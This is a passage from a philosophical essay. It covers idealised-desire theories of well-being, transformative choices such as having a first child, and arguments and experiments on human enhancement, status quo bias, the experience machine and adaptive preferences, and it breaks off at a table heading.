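In the serial version, the person lives the lives one after another and remembers them. But someone who remembers many first kisses can't experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone would. In the amnesia version, the person forgets each life before starting the next, so each experience is fresh. Somebody must still compare the lives afterwards, and it is hard to see who could. As Shemmer summarises the difficulty, the comparison requires a person to occupy conflicting points of view at once. Nobody can see the world as a devout nun and as a convinced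 atheist at the same time. *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Murphy 1999) quotes a passage in which Sobel also holds that our limitations help to shape how we value things, so a judge without them might not value things in a human way at all.

The best reply to Sobel is to require less of the judge. gwern argues that Sobel's case depends on the judge never making a mistake. If we allow mistakes, the judge can have incomplete information or sometimes contradict itself, as every human judge does. gwern also describes a 2006 thesis by Stephen Campbell, which proposes comparing lives in pairs and using points to break ties. Campbell accepts that the resulting ranking would be imprecise, but notes that people can't compare ice cream flavours with perfect precision either. Another 2006 thesis, by Anton Tupa, argues that a judge can assess a life without adopting the point of view of the person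 living it.

Railton suggests reaching full information in small steps. We have a fair idea of how Lonnie's wants would change if he learned what milk would do to him, and many small changes of belief could add up to a large one. Railton admits that this works only if the order of learning doesn't matter in the end. The order does matter in Sobel's example of first kisses, though it surely doesn't for most facts about milk.

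Someone wondering whether to have children needs to know only what life would be like with children and without them, which is much less than knowing every life open to them. But it may still be hard for one person to understand both lives at once, because parents cannot easily recover the outlook they had before having children.

#### Whether the informed person is still you

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind these theories as a bird's-eye view of all our possible lives. She objects that a person may not care what someone with that view wants. Rosati thinks that if something is good for you, learning that your informed self wants it for you should motivate you at least a little. It may not, because you can say that the informed person isn't really you. All that experience might even have given the informed person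 traits you would find repugnant. Suppose a man who has decided against having children hears that his informed self, after decades of family life, wants him to have three. He could dismiss that wish as sentimentality that those decades would produce in anybody.

According to Shemmer, Rosati is not sure how strong this is. She does not require the informed person to be the same person in the ordinary sense. The informed view can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made us want a better view. The man who decided against children because he expected to be a bad father should care if his informed self knows he would be a good one.

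Rosati also objects that these theories identify a person with their present motives, although people have ideals about who to be that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals can count among a person's motives. This reply helps with someone who wants to become less selfish, but not much when the experience changes the person's ideals.

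#### Whether the answer is any use

Simple cases make it appealing to define a person's good by what they would want if they were informed. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) gives two examples. Loeb would stop wanting to drink from a glass if he learned that it held poison, and he would be less keen to leave philosophy and become a lifeguard if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In each case he learns one fact and can act on it. Loeb doubts that a theory requiring full information serves the purposes that made these cases attractive. According to gwern's account of his argument, it would take lifetimes to learn enough, and what the person wanted could keep changing as they learned more. Limiting the relevant facts to the science of the person's own day would make what is good for them depend implausibly on when they lived.

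gwern replies that a sufficiently powerful mind would not have these human limits, and that the laws of physics do not rule such a mind out. This may rescue the definition, but it doesn't help somebody who has to decide by next year whether to have a child. For that purpose it is better to add the most important missing facts and see whether the wish changes. A wish that persists has survived those facts, which is less than full information but is at least something we can find out.

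### Why correct wants at all?

*Why Idealize?* (Enoch 2005) questions why subjectivists, who hold that a person's wants make things good for that person, should appeal to what the person would want with full information. Enoch compares this to changing the batteries in a watch. New batteries can make the watch more accurate only because the correct time does not depend on the watch. If our wants determine what is good for us, it is unclear what information could correct. Informed wants match our judgements about well-being better than actual wants do, but Enoch thinks that subjectivists who adopt them for that reason are making an ad hoc change to their theory.

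Sobel, who had criticised full-information theories in 1994, defends them here. He agrees that information helps us track an independent fact, but says that this fact is about what an option would be like, not whether it is good. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might ask them to cleanse their palate between flavours, and vary the order in case toothpaste affects the first taste. We can do this without knowing beforehand which flavour is the right answer. Sobel also describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. In a sense she wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would have.

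Enoch wrote a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but Sobel's answer still seems right as far as it goes. It supports giving people an accurate idea of their options. A further defence is needed for making them more intelligent than understanding those options requires, or for surrounding them with friends who have already accepted the offer. Sobel acknowledges that his answer also works only if accurate forecasts are possible, and his own example of the first kiss is a reason to doubt that anyone could accurately forecast every possible life.

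Sobel attributes another reply to Donald Hubin, who counts only the intrinsic wants a person actually has, not idealised ones. On this view, people's disappointment at getting what they asked for is a sign that they never wanted it for its own sake. This fits the man who wants gin, because his underlying want never changes. It is harder to apply to a parent, whose intrinsic wants may change when the child arrives.

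### Choosing to have a first child

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some ordinary choices involve knowledge that nobody can have in advance. In *Transformative experiences*, an exchange on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, she distinguishes two kinds of change. An epistemically transformative experience teaches you something you could learn only by having that kind of experience, such as what a durian tastes like. A personally transformative experience changes you deeply, for instance by changing your core preferences. Paul calls an experience transformative when it does both.

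Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, applies this to people deciding whether to have their first child. She argues that they cannot know what being a parent would be like, any more than someone who has never seen colour can know what it is like to see red. So they can't say how good it would be for them or compare it with staying childless. Paul concludes that it is not rational to choose either option by imagining what parenthood would be like, though this seems a natural way to decide. She sets adoption aside for simplicity but thinks a version of the argument applies to it.

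The personal change makes the problem worse. Suppose that before having a child, Paul expects to be unhappy as a mother, but according to the data she will be happy once she is one. For most decisions she would follow the data. Here she asks whether she would really be happier or would just be a different person, and she can't answer by introspection.

#### Partial knowledge, testimony and statistics

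Several critics think prospective parents can know enough. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue that new experiences resemble familiar ones, so people often know enough about a new experience to estimate how much they would like it. Sharadin (2015) likewise argues that reasonable expectations about parenthood are enough for a rational decision. Gelman mentions people who have helped look after younger siblings, nieces or nephews. Paul answers that babysitting doesn't include forming an attachment to one's own child, which is the part that transforms people. That attachment also depends partly on what the child is like.

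In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) denies that pregnancy and parenthood are unknowable in the way Paul claims. Even if they were, Harman says, a woman could rely on what parents tell her about the value of their experience. One worry is that parents are glad their children exist and may mistake this for evidence that their own lives are better. It can be reasonable to be glad that a particular child exists even if one's life has gone worse as a result. Harman still thinks people's testimony about their own lives is generally reliable, and some parents do say they regret having children.

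Statistics might correct for the errors of individual parents. L. A. Paul accepts that we can decide by impersonal facts about how people usually respond. In *Becoming a Vampire*, a chapter of her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, she worries that this drops the personal perspective from which we expect to make such choices. That is a real loss, but it doesn't make the choice irrational. The psychologist Paul Bloom, also writing in the exchange on Gelman's blog, points out that introspection can be worse than useless if it is systematically wrong. In *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"*, Gelman (2025) holds, as he did in 2013, that people can decide rationally whether to try for a child.

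Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, accept that people can't know what parenthood will be like but doubt that this usually decides the matter. They imagine Mary, who gives a weight of 0.4 to what her partner wants, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to what having a child would be like. Her partner very much wants a child, which scores 1 for having one and 0 for not. Money scores 0.5 either way. If *v* is the unknown score, between 0 and 1, for what having a child would be like, and the score for remaining childless is 1 − *v*, the totals are:

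- having a child: 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25*v* = 0.575 + 0.25*v*
- remaining childless: 0.4 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25(1 − *v*) = 0.425 − 0.25*v*

Having a child scores higher whatever *v* is, so Mary can choose without knowing *v*. Suppose instead that she gave the experience a weight of 0.6 and each of the other considerations 0.2. The totals would be 0.3 + 0.6*v* for having a child and 0.7 − 0.6*v* for not having one. Having a child would then score higher only if *v* were above one third, which she could not tell from imagination alone. In Reuter and Messerli's studies, people often gave the experience only a minor role in such decisions. But these are people's own reports of what matters to them, and they may be as unreliable as other stated values.

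### Would the wish for children survive?

Even if all of Paul's critics are right, they show only that people can choose sensibly without full information. A childless woman who reads the statistics and talks to twenty parents may have excellent reasons for having a child. She still doesn't know what being a parent is like, just as healthy people lack a patient's first-hand knowledge of an illness.

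The claim that her wish would survive full information could therefore mean two things. The first is that she would still want a child after learning everything other people can tell her, such as the costs, the lost sleep and how satisfied parents say they are. Researchers could test this by giving people the facts and asking again, and some would probably change their minds. The second is that she would still want a child if she knew what being a parent was like. Nobody can test this while she is childless, and her answer once she is a parent is hard to interpret because she may love a particular child and be unable to imagine wanting anything else. Her earlier wish may have survived, or a new one may have replaced it.

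People who never wanted children but had them anyway could help distinguish these possibilities. If they came to value parenthood as much as people who had planned it, the experience would be enough to produce the value, and a parent's contentment would be poor evidence that an earlier wish had survived. Similarly, PashaKamyshev, who stopped sharing Soares's view of genes after marrying and having a child, may have learned something about what he had always wanted or come to want something else.

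Paul's argument is less of a problem for the DNA offer than for the decision to have a child at all, because the parent gets a child either way. Someone who already has children would know most of what the two options have in common. But nobody knows whether parents would form the same attachment to a child without DNA, and statistics and testimony can't help because no one has raised such a child.

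## Enhancement of the person who judges

Telling parents everything about the DNA offer would leave them as intelligent as before, whereas enhancement would change the parents themselves. The two conditions overlap because some facts are too complicated for anyone to grasp unaided. Nick Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* (2003) gives two examples of abilities people lack, visualising a 200-dimensional sphere and reading every book in the Library of Congress with perfect recall and understanding. Gaining such abilities might only help a person take in more facts, or it might also change what bores them, whom they like to talk to and how much a strange idea bothers them. An enhanced parent who accepts the DNA offer may therefore have understood it better or come to care about different things.

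### Does intelligence make strange offers attractive?

Yudkowsky expected smarter parents to be more likely to accept the DNA offer because they handle abstractions more easily, so a weird idea soon feels like part of something they already understand. On this account, people refuse partly because the offer is strange and unpleasant to think about. Smarter parents would get over that feeling and decide by weighing the child's health against whatever else they care about.

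If that is how it works, a parent's answer could change while their values stayed the same. Suppose, in the points used earlier, that Fay puts the DNA at 5 and the strangeness at 25. Her objections add up to 30, so she refuses a health gain of 20. If greater intelligence reduced the strangeness to 3, her objections would add up to 8 and she would accept, though she would still value the DNA at 5. Dev, who values the DNA at 30, would still refuse unless intelligence also changed how much he valued it, and being at ease with abstractions is no reason to expect that.

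It is also unclear whether intelligence is what matters. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who wrote in 1924 that nearly every biological invention would seem indecent and unnatural to people who had never heard of it. If he was right, the feeling may fade with familiarity, which doesn't require high intelligence. A quick thinker might get used to the idea of DNA-free children in a week and an average thinker in ten years, but both might then give the same answer.

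Yudkowsky's claim would be doubtful if people who were good at abstract thought and thoroughly used to the idea of enhancement still refused it. Francis Fukuyama, Michael Sandel and Leon Kass somewhat fit this description. All three have made careers out of abstract argument, and Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, lists them among the prominent sceptics about enhancement. They are an imperfect test, because none of them has been offered the choice of a healthier child.

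If Yudkowsky replied that they were still not intelligent enough, an opponent could just as easily say that Yudkowsky would refuse if he were wiser. A testable version of the claim might predict that, among people who have known about the offer for a year, those with higher scores on a reasoning test refuse less often. If the refusal rate stayed level as scores rose, that version would be wrong, regardless of what people with an IQ of 300 would choose.

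### Values that nobody can appreciate yet

Bostrom uses Lewis's theory to argue that we may have values that only an enhanced person could appreciate. The full acquaintance that the theory requires may take senses or intelligence that no human has. Chimpanzees cannot understand human ambitions or philosophies, and Bostrom suggests that we may be equally unable to understand those of posthumans, beings with vastly greater capacities than ours. There may therefore be ways of living that you would want to want if you could experience them properly. On Lewis's theory, these are already your values, because they depend on how you are now disposed to respond, even though you could not name them if asked.

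If this is right, no survey could produce a complete list of anyone's values, but the values people do state may still be correct. Bostrom says that we can explore posthuman values without giving up our current ones, since the posthuman values may be among them.

A person's present dispositions may not determine what they would want with new faculties. If someone raised a chimpanzee's intelligence until it loved opera, this would hardly show that opera had been one of its values all along, because a different way of raising its intelligence might have produced a chimpanzee that loved mathematics and found opera dull. The problem is less serious for small changes. A person who loves music and gains a better ear will probably want more music. No one knows what a person would want with a mind a thousand times faster than ours.

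Bostrom also compares us to children who can't see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. The comparison is good, but it doesn't clearly support him. An eight-year-old may sincerely say that kissing is disgusting and think otherwise at eighteen. Puberty has given them a new desire, so it would be odd to say the eight-year-old valued romance all along and had only failed to understand it.

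### Asking the people who already have more

In the 2008 paper, Bostrom argues that becoming posthuman could be good for most people. He relies partly on the judgement of people who already have more of a capacity than most. Very old people, who know most about living to a great age, usually prefer to go on living, overwhelmingly so if their health is at least fair. People with unusual musical or intellectual gifts seem to him at least as eager to develop them as people with few gifts. Bostrom infers that if those who know a capacity best want more of it, increases beyond the present human range would probably be worth having too.

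He admits that the claim about gifted people rests on anecdote and personal observation. They might want to improve because success brings them money and esteem. To remove that motive, he imagines people in solitary confinement for life with books, paints and musical instruments, and guesses that the most gifted would still be at least as likely to work at their gifts. In a footnote he raises the more serious problem that people may have become good at something because they wanted to be good at it from the start. Children who hate practising the violin mostly give it up, so we should expect adult violinists to think practice worthwhile.

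Bostrom calls his argument defeasible, meaning that further facts could overturn it. Even the best judges we have are not perfectly rational or informed, and they might stop valuing enhancement if they knew more. He also argues from variety, imagining a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley and a sage who reports plains, forests and a sea beyond the ridge. It would be strange if the valley held everything worth having. Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched. The argument makes it likely that some enhanced lives would be very good, but it gives much weaker support for trusting whatever an enhanced person happens to want.

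Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, holds that the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman is that it would be better for us, and rejects Bostrom's defence of that reason.

### What enhancement might take away

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which takes abilities to levels within or close to what people can now reach, but opposes radical enhancement, which goes far beyond that. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014) explains his reasoning with the example of chess. A good player can win prize money, which is an external good. Chess also has internal goods, such as working out a strategy, which a player can have only by playing. Agar suspects that people who want unlimited enhancement are thinking of external goods, which may keep increasing with ability, while internal goods may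 not. An extra 100 IQ points might make a person's life better, while an extra 500 might make it worse.

Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, stored 700,000 games and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. Agar thinks that a player with a brain chip that powerful would lose the experience of developing a talent over time, and that the game would lose its point if every player had one. Replying to Agar's 2014 book *Truly Human Enhancement*, a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says that people that brilliant would find problems hard enough to suit them. Bostrom likewise says that someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg may still delight in folk songs. These are good answers to the worry that enhanced people would be bored, but they are less comforting to someone who loves chess now and doesn't want to stop loving it.

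Agar calls a change transformative if it warrants a significant change in how a person evaluates their experiences, beliefs or achievements. His example is the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over sleeping people. The victims keep their memories but can no longer feel love or ambition. They think life is much better this way, and they try to convert everyone else. Their approval is no evidence of whether the people still awake ought to join them. An enhanced judge's approval could be just as worthless as evidence, which strengthens Rosati's worry that a fully informed self may not really be you.

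People who dread a change in values can be wrong about it. The reviewer gives the examples of Romans who felt this way about Christians and American segregationists who felt this way about civil rights. But many white Americans came to reject segregation through argument and example, without having their brains altered. Shemmer's requirement that an ideal adviser be able to justify the advice would help to tell these cases apart. It works best for small enhancements, because a posthuman might be no more able to explain its values to us than we are to explain philosophy to a chimpanzee. We would therefore find it hardest to check the judges who had the most to teach us.

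Agar's later work concerns particular people as well as activities. Agar and McDonald (2017) argue in *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job* that almost all humans have a compelling reason to reject too much enhancement, because they would risk losing their relationships. In the Bible, Job loses his ten children and later has ten more, but most parents would not think that the second ten made up for the loss of the first.

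Bostrom's optimistic picture of enhancement includes a small loss of this kind. He imagines that you become healthier and cleverer, and feel a deeper affection for those you love. You also stop spending your weekends in the pub with your old friends talking about football, and find new friends who discuss things that now seem more significant to you. Bostrom says your life has improved by any reasonable criteria. But if you valued those friendships for their own sake, that value has not survived, and you might have objected if someone had described the change beforehand.

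Blackford agrees with Agar that we have to choose by the values we hold now, but thinks these usually include some openness to change. People train as doctors or become parents knowing that their priorities will shift. They can also watch others who have done so, but nobody has yet gone through radical enhancement. Blackford therefore recommends moving in small steps, with chances to take stock. Small steps would also help with judging values, because someone who had taken one could still explain themselves to those who had not. But many small steps could eventually turn someone into a person they would not have wanted to become at the start, even if each step looked reasonable at the time.

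### Are trained thinkers better judges?

Nobody can interview a radically enhanced person, but professional philosophers have some of what Yudkowsky thinks matters, since they regularly work with strange and abstract cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether this experience makes their moral judgements more stable. They gave hypothetical moral scenarios in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The scenarios concerned harm as a means versus a side effect, doing harm versus allowing it, and whether luck affects how much blame a person deserves. The order should not matter, but it shifted the judgements of all three groups by similar amounts. It also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

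Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, went on to test how the wording of a choice affects the answer, which is known as framing. They used a version of a well-known puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people. In its usual form, one programme is certain to save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. Some readers are told that the first programme will save 200 people, and others that it will let 400 die. Framing affected philosophers no less than other academics. The researchers also made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects.

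According to the study, as quoted in the forum post *Philosophy professors fail on basic philosophy problems*, 94 per cent of the philosophers had PhDs, and the researchers could find no level of philosophical expertise that made the effects smaller. Later studies have confirmed the findings on order effects, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*.

These experiments mainly compared philosophers with other academics, who are presumably about as intelligent, so the results show only that philosophical training made no difference. They don't test the effect of intelligence. A pause in the middle of a questionnaire also involves much less reflection than someone might give to a decision about a child. But the results do count against assuming that people who are more comfortable with abstractions will be less swayed by how a question is presented.

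Answers about enhancement can change with the question. Bostrom describes a survey in which people were asked how long they would like to live, given what they expected their own old age to be like. Only 27 per cent said 100 or more. When later asked whether living to 100 or older would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and avoiding tobacco, alcohol and stress, 64 per cent said yes. Bostrom suspects that the first question seemed like an idle game, so people gave the answer they thought others would approve of. Another possible explanation is that the first question made people think of decline, while the list of healthy habits made them picture a fitter old age.

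Tobia and colleagues point out that anyone who defends philosophers' intuitions as expert has to show that those intuitions are better than other people's, not just different. The same applies to an enhanced person's judgments. If clever parents accept the DNA offer and other parents refuse it, the clever parents might be better at seeing what matters, or they might just be less squeamish.

### Why comparing people today is not enough

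A poll could find out whether graduates, or people who do well on reasoning tests, are more willing to accept enhancement. The gene-editing poll described earlier made a similar comparison based on knowledge, and found somewhat more approval among people who already knew about the technology. A similar gap between graduates and others would not necessarily show what everyone would think if they were cleverer.

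A gap like that can appear even if education changes nobody's mind. Suppose that 60 per cent of people who grew up reading science fiction would accept the DNA offer, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else, and that going to university changes neither figure. Suppose also that 80 per cent of graduates grew up reading it, compared with 30 per cent of non-graduates.

| | Science fiction readers who accept | Others who accept | Total accepting |
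|---|---|---|---|
| 100 graduates | 48 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 52 |
| 100 non-graduates | 18 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 32 |

In this example, graduates' acceptance rate is 20 points higher, but sending a non-graduate to university would not make that person more likely to accept. Something similar may be true of Yudkowsky, who told Patel that he took his ethos from the science fiction in his parents' library. His readiness to accept the offer may come as much from those books as from his intelligence.

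Following the same people as they changed would give better evidence. Researchers could survey pupils about enhancement before and after a change in the law kept some of them at school for an extra year, and compare them with pupils who had just missed it. But the extra year would bring new friends and teachers as well as sharper reasoning, so any change in their views might not come from the reasoning. It would also raise test scores by a few points at most. Agar warns about gains of hundreds of points, and he thinks the benefits of moderate enhancement don't show what would happen after gains that large.

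## Social normalisation

When Patel predicted that parents would refuse the DNA offer, Yudkowsky asked him to suppose that all their friends were accepting it. This condition may remove the distorting effect of the distaste for new inventions that Haldane described. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* gives the example of coffee, which some countries banned as an unacceptable drug before people accepted it. A parent whose friends all had healthy children without DNA would no longer find such children strange, and could judge the offer by its effects.

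But people also copy their friends to fit in, so the social acceptance condition may add a distortion. It also changes the facts. If no other child in the class ever gets ill, a child who does will miss lessons that the others attend, and might struggle to find a doctor who still treats measles. Parents who accept the offer in that world may only be sparing their child the disadvantages of being different.

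The points used earlier show how these effects can produce the same answer. Fay counts 5 points against the offer for the DNA and 25 for its strangeness. Dev counts 30 against it for the DNA and none for strangeness. The health gain is worth 20, so both now refuse by 10 points. Suppose that once everyone else has accepted, the offer no longer seems strange, and a child who differs from its classmates loses 12 points.

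| Parent | Now | Strangeness gone | Strangeness gone and the child pays for being different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | −10, refuses | +15, accepts | +27, accepts |
| Dev | −10, refuses | −10, refuses | +2, accepts |

Dev accepts only because refusing would now hurt his child, and he values DNA as much as before. A third parent might come to value DNA less because their friends had stopped caring about it. Anyone counting acceptances would record the same result for all three.

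### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord argue in *The Reversal Test* (2006) that much of the opposition to human enhancement may come from status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. One study they cite asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose the combination they already had, and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable one. In the group with the less reliable supply, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. It is very unlikely that both groups already had the service that suited them.

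Preferring what one has is not always a mistake. In another experiment, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a questionnaire, and about 90 per cent turned down a swap. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have grown fond of what they had been given, which would not be irrational. They therefore restrict their argument to judgements about whether a change would have good consequences overall.

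*The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022) reports four studies of how 2,454 adults judged technology. Participants thought better of an unfamiliar technology when they were told it was invented before they were born. This may be partly reasonable, since people have had longer to discover an older technology's dangers.

The reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias. Suppose we ask people who think it would be bad to make everybody more intelligent whether it would be good to make everybody less intelligent. Most will oppose that too. They must then believe that the present level is better than the levels just above and just below it. Few of the possible levels can be better than both, so Bostrom and Ord ask these people to explain why ours should be one of them. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

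People sometimes have a good reason to prefer the current level of a trait. Natural selection, for example, would have removed hearts that were much too large or too small for the body. Bostrom and Ord doubt that this argument works for intelligence, because a bigger brain used to need scarce food and make birth more dangerous, and both problems are now much smaller. A person can also reasonably oppose making everyone four inches taller without wanting everyone to be shorter, because the change would cause trouble with clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit.

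Others pass the test by welcoming the opposite change. Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to what they did not choose, and he seems to believe that they already influence their children too much. The US President's Council on Bioethics did less well. It raised many worries about longer lives and said it would not favour shorter ones, but denied that the present lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that the Council then dropped the subject.

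The simple test does not work for DNA because every child's body already runs entirely on it, so we can't ask parents whether they would like more. A parent who thinks that all is better than some is not assuming that the current amount happens to be best.

### Poison in the water

An opponent of enhancement might accept that the present level of intelligence is not ideal but still argue that changing it would be too costly or risky. Bostrom and Ord designed the two-stage double reversal test to address this objection.

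1. A poison that nobody can remove enters the water supply and causes mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise people's intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Bostrom and Ord think that people should surely take it.
2. Many years later the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were before the disaster. It would be absurd to pour in more poison to prevent this.

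People would then end up much as if they had taken the therapy with no poison in the water. Bostrom and Ord conclude that if it is good to let intelligence rise in the second stage, there is a strong case for taking the therapy now.

A similar story is possible for the DNA offer. Suppose a virus that attacks DNA makes children sicker, and parents switch to the new material to keep their children as healthy as today's. Later the virus dies out, leaving their children much healthier than today's. Few parents would then go back to DNA and have sicker children. By the same reasoning, parents ought to accept the offer now.

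Bostrom and Ord consider the objection that people in the poisoning story would have got used to the therapy, so they would find enhancement less uncomfortable than we do. They think this effect would be far too small to justify opposing enhancement. That seems right for intelligence, which helps cure diseases whether or not people are used to it. It is less convincing for DNA, because we want to know whether parents value DNA for its own sake, and people who have lived for decades among children without DNA may have lost an attachment their grandparents had. Their refusal to go back would show what they value, but not that their grandparents had been mistaken about what they valued.

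### Leaving the experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted while you floated in a tank. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would decline to plug in, because they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, Weijers (2013) put the question to 79 students, and 66 preferred reality.

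De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected that people mainly dislike leaving the life they know, whether it is real or not. His scenario reverses the usual choice of whether to enter an experience machine. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, explains that you have spent your whole life in such a machine by mistake, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard gave each group of 24 students a different description of their real lives outside the machine.

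| Real life | Would return to reality |
|---|---|
| No description | 54 per cent |
| Prisoner in a maximum security prison | 13 per cent |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50 per cent |

Neither a preference for reality nor attachment to one's present life can explain the students' choices alone. Half of them stayed in the machine even when they could have had both reality and a fortune, and if attachment were the only influence, the prison would have made no difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives the 13 per cent as the share who choose reality when people imagine that they are already plugged in, but that figure comes from the prison version, which gives people a strong reason to stay.

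Leaving the experience machine would also mean losing everyone you know. The philosopher Basil Smith raised this against De Brigard, and his own experiments suggested that the prospect of this loss made status quo bias look larger than it was. It would be odd to call wanting to keep your friends a bias, since it is an attachment to particular people. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) also mentions risk aversion as a possible influence.

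Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, also objects that De Brigard's scenario reverses status quo bias in the machine's favour rather than removing it. Weijers tried to balance the bias with a scenario in which a stranger, Boris, has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and enjoyed his time in the machine far more. Boris must now choose one or the other for good. About 55 per cent of students thought he should choose the machine, compared with 16 per cent who would enter Nozick's.

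The status quo explains only part of this increase of about 40 points. According to *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), rewording the scenario to remove irrelevant worries accounted for 16 points, asking about a stranger for 12, and the half-and-half life for 12. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken people's attachment to their own present lives, so the status quo probably explains between 12 and 24 points.

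Boris's life in the machine would also be much more pleasant. Someone could value reality for its own sake and still tell him to choose the machine, just as a parent who values DNA could accept a large enough gain in health. Rowland therefore repeated the experiment but made Boris equally happy either way. Of 81 people, 73 chose reality. The encyclopedia objects that participants had no option to say both lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked them to explain their choices. Most of the 73 wrote that reality matters in itself, and only one said that the choice made no difference.

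Rowland's experiment corresponds to the DNA control, which offers no health benefit. The experiment revealed an attachment that a larger reward had hidden.

In another variation, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill, and the share who chose pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. A pill is more familiar than a tank with electrodes, which may explain some of the rise. According to the encyclopedia, the pill also leaves people's perception of the world intact, so they give up less by taking it.

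Weijers came closest to testing Yudkowsky's condition. In a 2018 experiment, 42 per cent of 140 Americans thought they should enter a machine of their own. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered theirs, 68 per cent thought they should follow. The 26-point rise may have little to do with the machine's seeming less strange, because people who stayed out would never see their family and friends again, while those who entered would at least seem to be with improved versions of them. Parents wouldn't lose their friends by refusing the DNA offer, so Weijers's result probably exaggerates how much their friends' acceptance would affect their choice.

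### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster recalls the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are unripe. The fox thinks he loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, but his opinion is a poor justification for doing so, since he holds it only because he can't have them. Elster calls preferences shaped this way adaptive preferences. He asks why a society should base its choices on what people want if people adjust their wants to what they can get.

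LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes a general concern that deprived people get used to their circumstances and report more well-being than those circumstances warrant. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has raised this concern about women who don't object to lower wages than men, or to harsh treatment at home, because they have never known anything else. She is a proponent of the capability approach, which judges a society by what its members are able to do and be.

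Bruckner replies in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many preferences philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational. For Bruckner, whether such a preference is worth acting on depends on how the person would appraise it. A footballer who is not good enough to turn professional may come to love coaching. The footballer can know that the lost career explains this change and still think coaching is a good way to live.

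If the fox admitted that he called the grapes unripe only because they were out of reach, he would have no reason to go on believing it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that adaptive preferences are bad because they depend on covert influence, meaning that people can keep them only while unaware of what explains them. Colburn contrasts these with character planning, in which people knowingly adjust their aims to what is possible for them.

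This suggests asking parents who accept the offer once their friends have whether they could say "I came to want this because everyone around me was doing it" and still want it. Some could, just as people who grew up with a cuisine know why they like it and don't like it any less. A parent who could keep wanting it only by denying the neighbours' influence would be more like the fox.

Custom may have produced a wish even if the person wants to have it. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she wanted to. In Lewis's sense she values obedience, because she wants to want it, yet her reluctance may be more truly her own. Similarly, parents in a society without DNA might feel a pang at giving it up and be ashamed of the pang.

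The same suspicion applies to parents' current attachment to DNA. Nobody today can have a child without DNA, so a parent who says they wouldn't want one is in the fox's position, rejecting something out of reach. They have also heard since school that DNA makes people who they are. If the offer became normal and clinics stopped helping people to conceive in the old way, parents who said they didn't miss DNA would be in that position instead. In either case custom formed the preference, and we can't tell from that alone which preference is better. The woman in Friedman's example has a complaint against her upbringing because it taught her to serve someone else at her own expense. We would need a similar reason to prefer one custom to the other.

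### Does acceptance follow use?

Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) tested whether other people's choices affect willingness to use reproductive technology. In January 2022 they asked 6,823 Americans each about one of three services that would slightly raise a child's chance of attending a top-100 college. The services were screening embryos by adding up the effects of many genetic variants, editing an embryo's genes, and a course for the SAT, a college admissions test. Respondents assumed that the service was free and, for the genetic services, that it was safe and they were already having in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body. The researchers told a random half that 1 in 10 people in a similar position used the service, and the others that 9 in 10 did.

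| Service | Average stated likelihood of use | Increase when 9 in 10 others use it |
|---|---|---|
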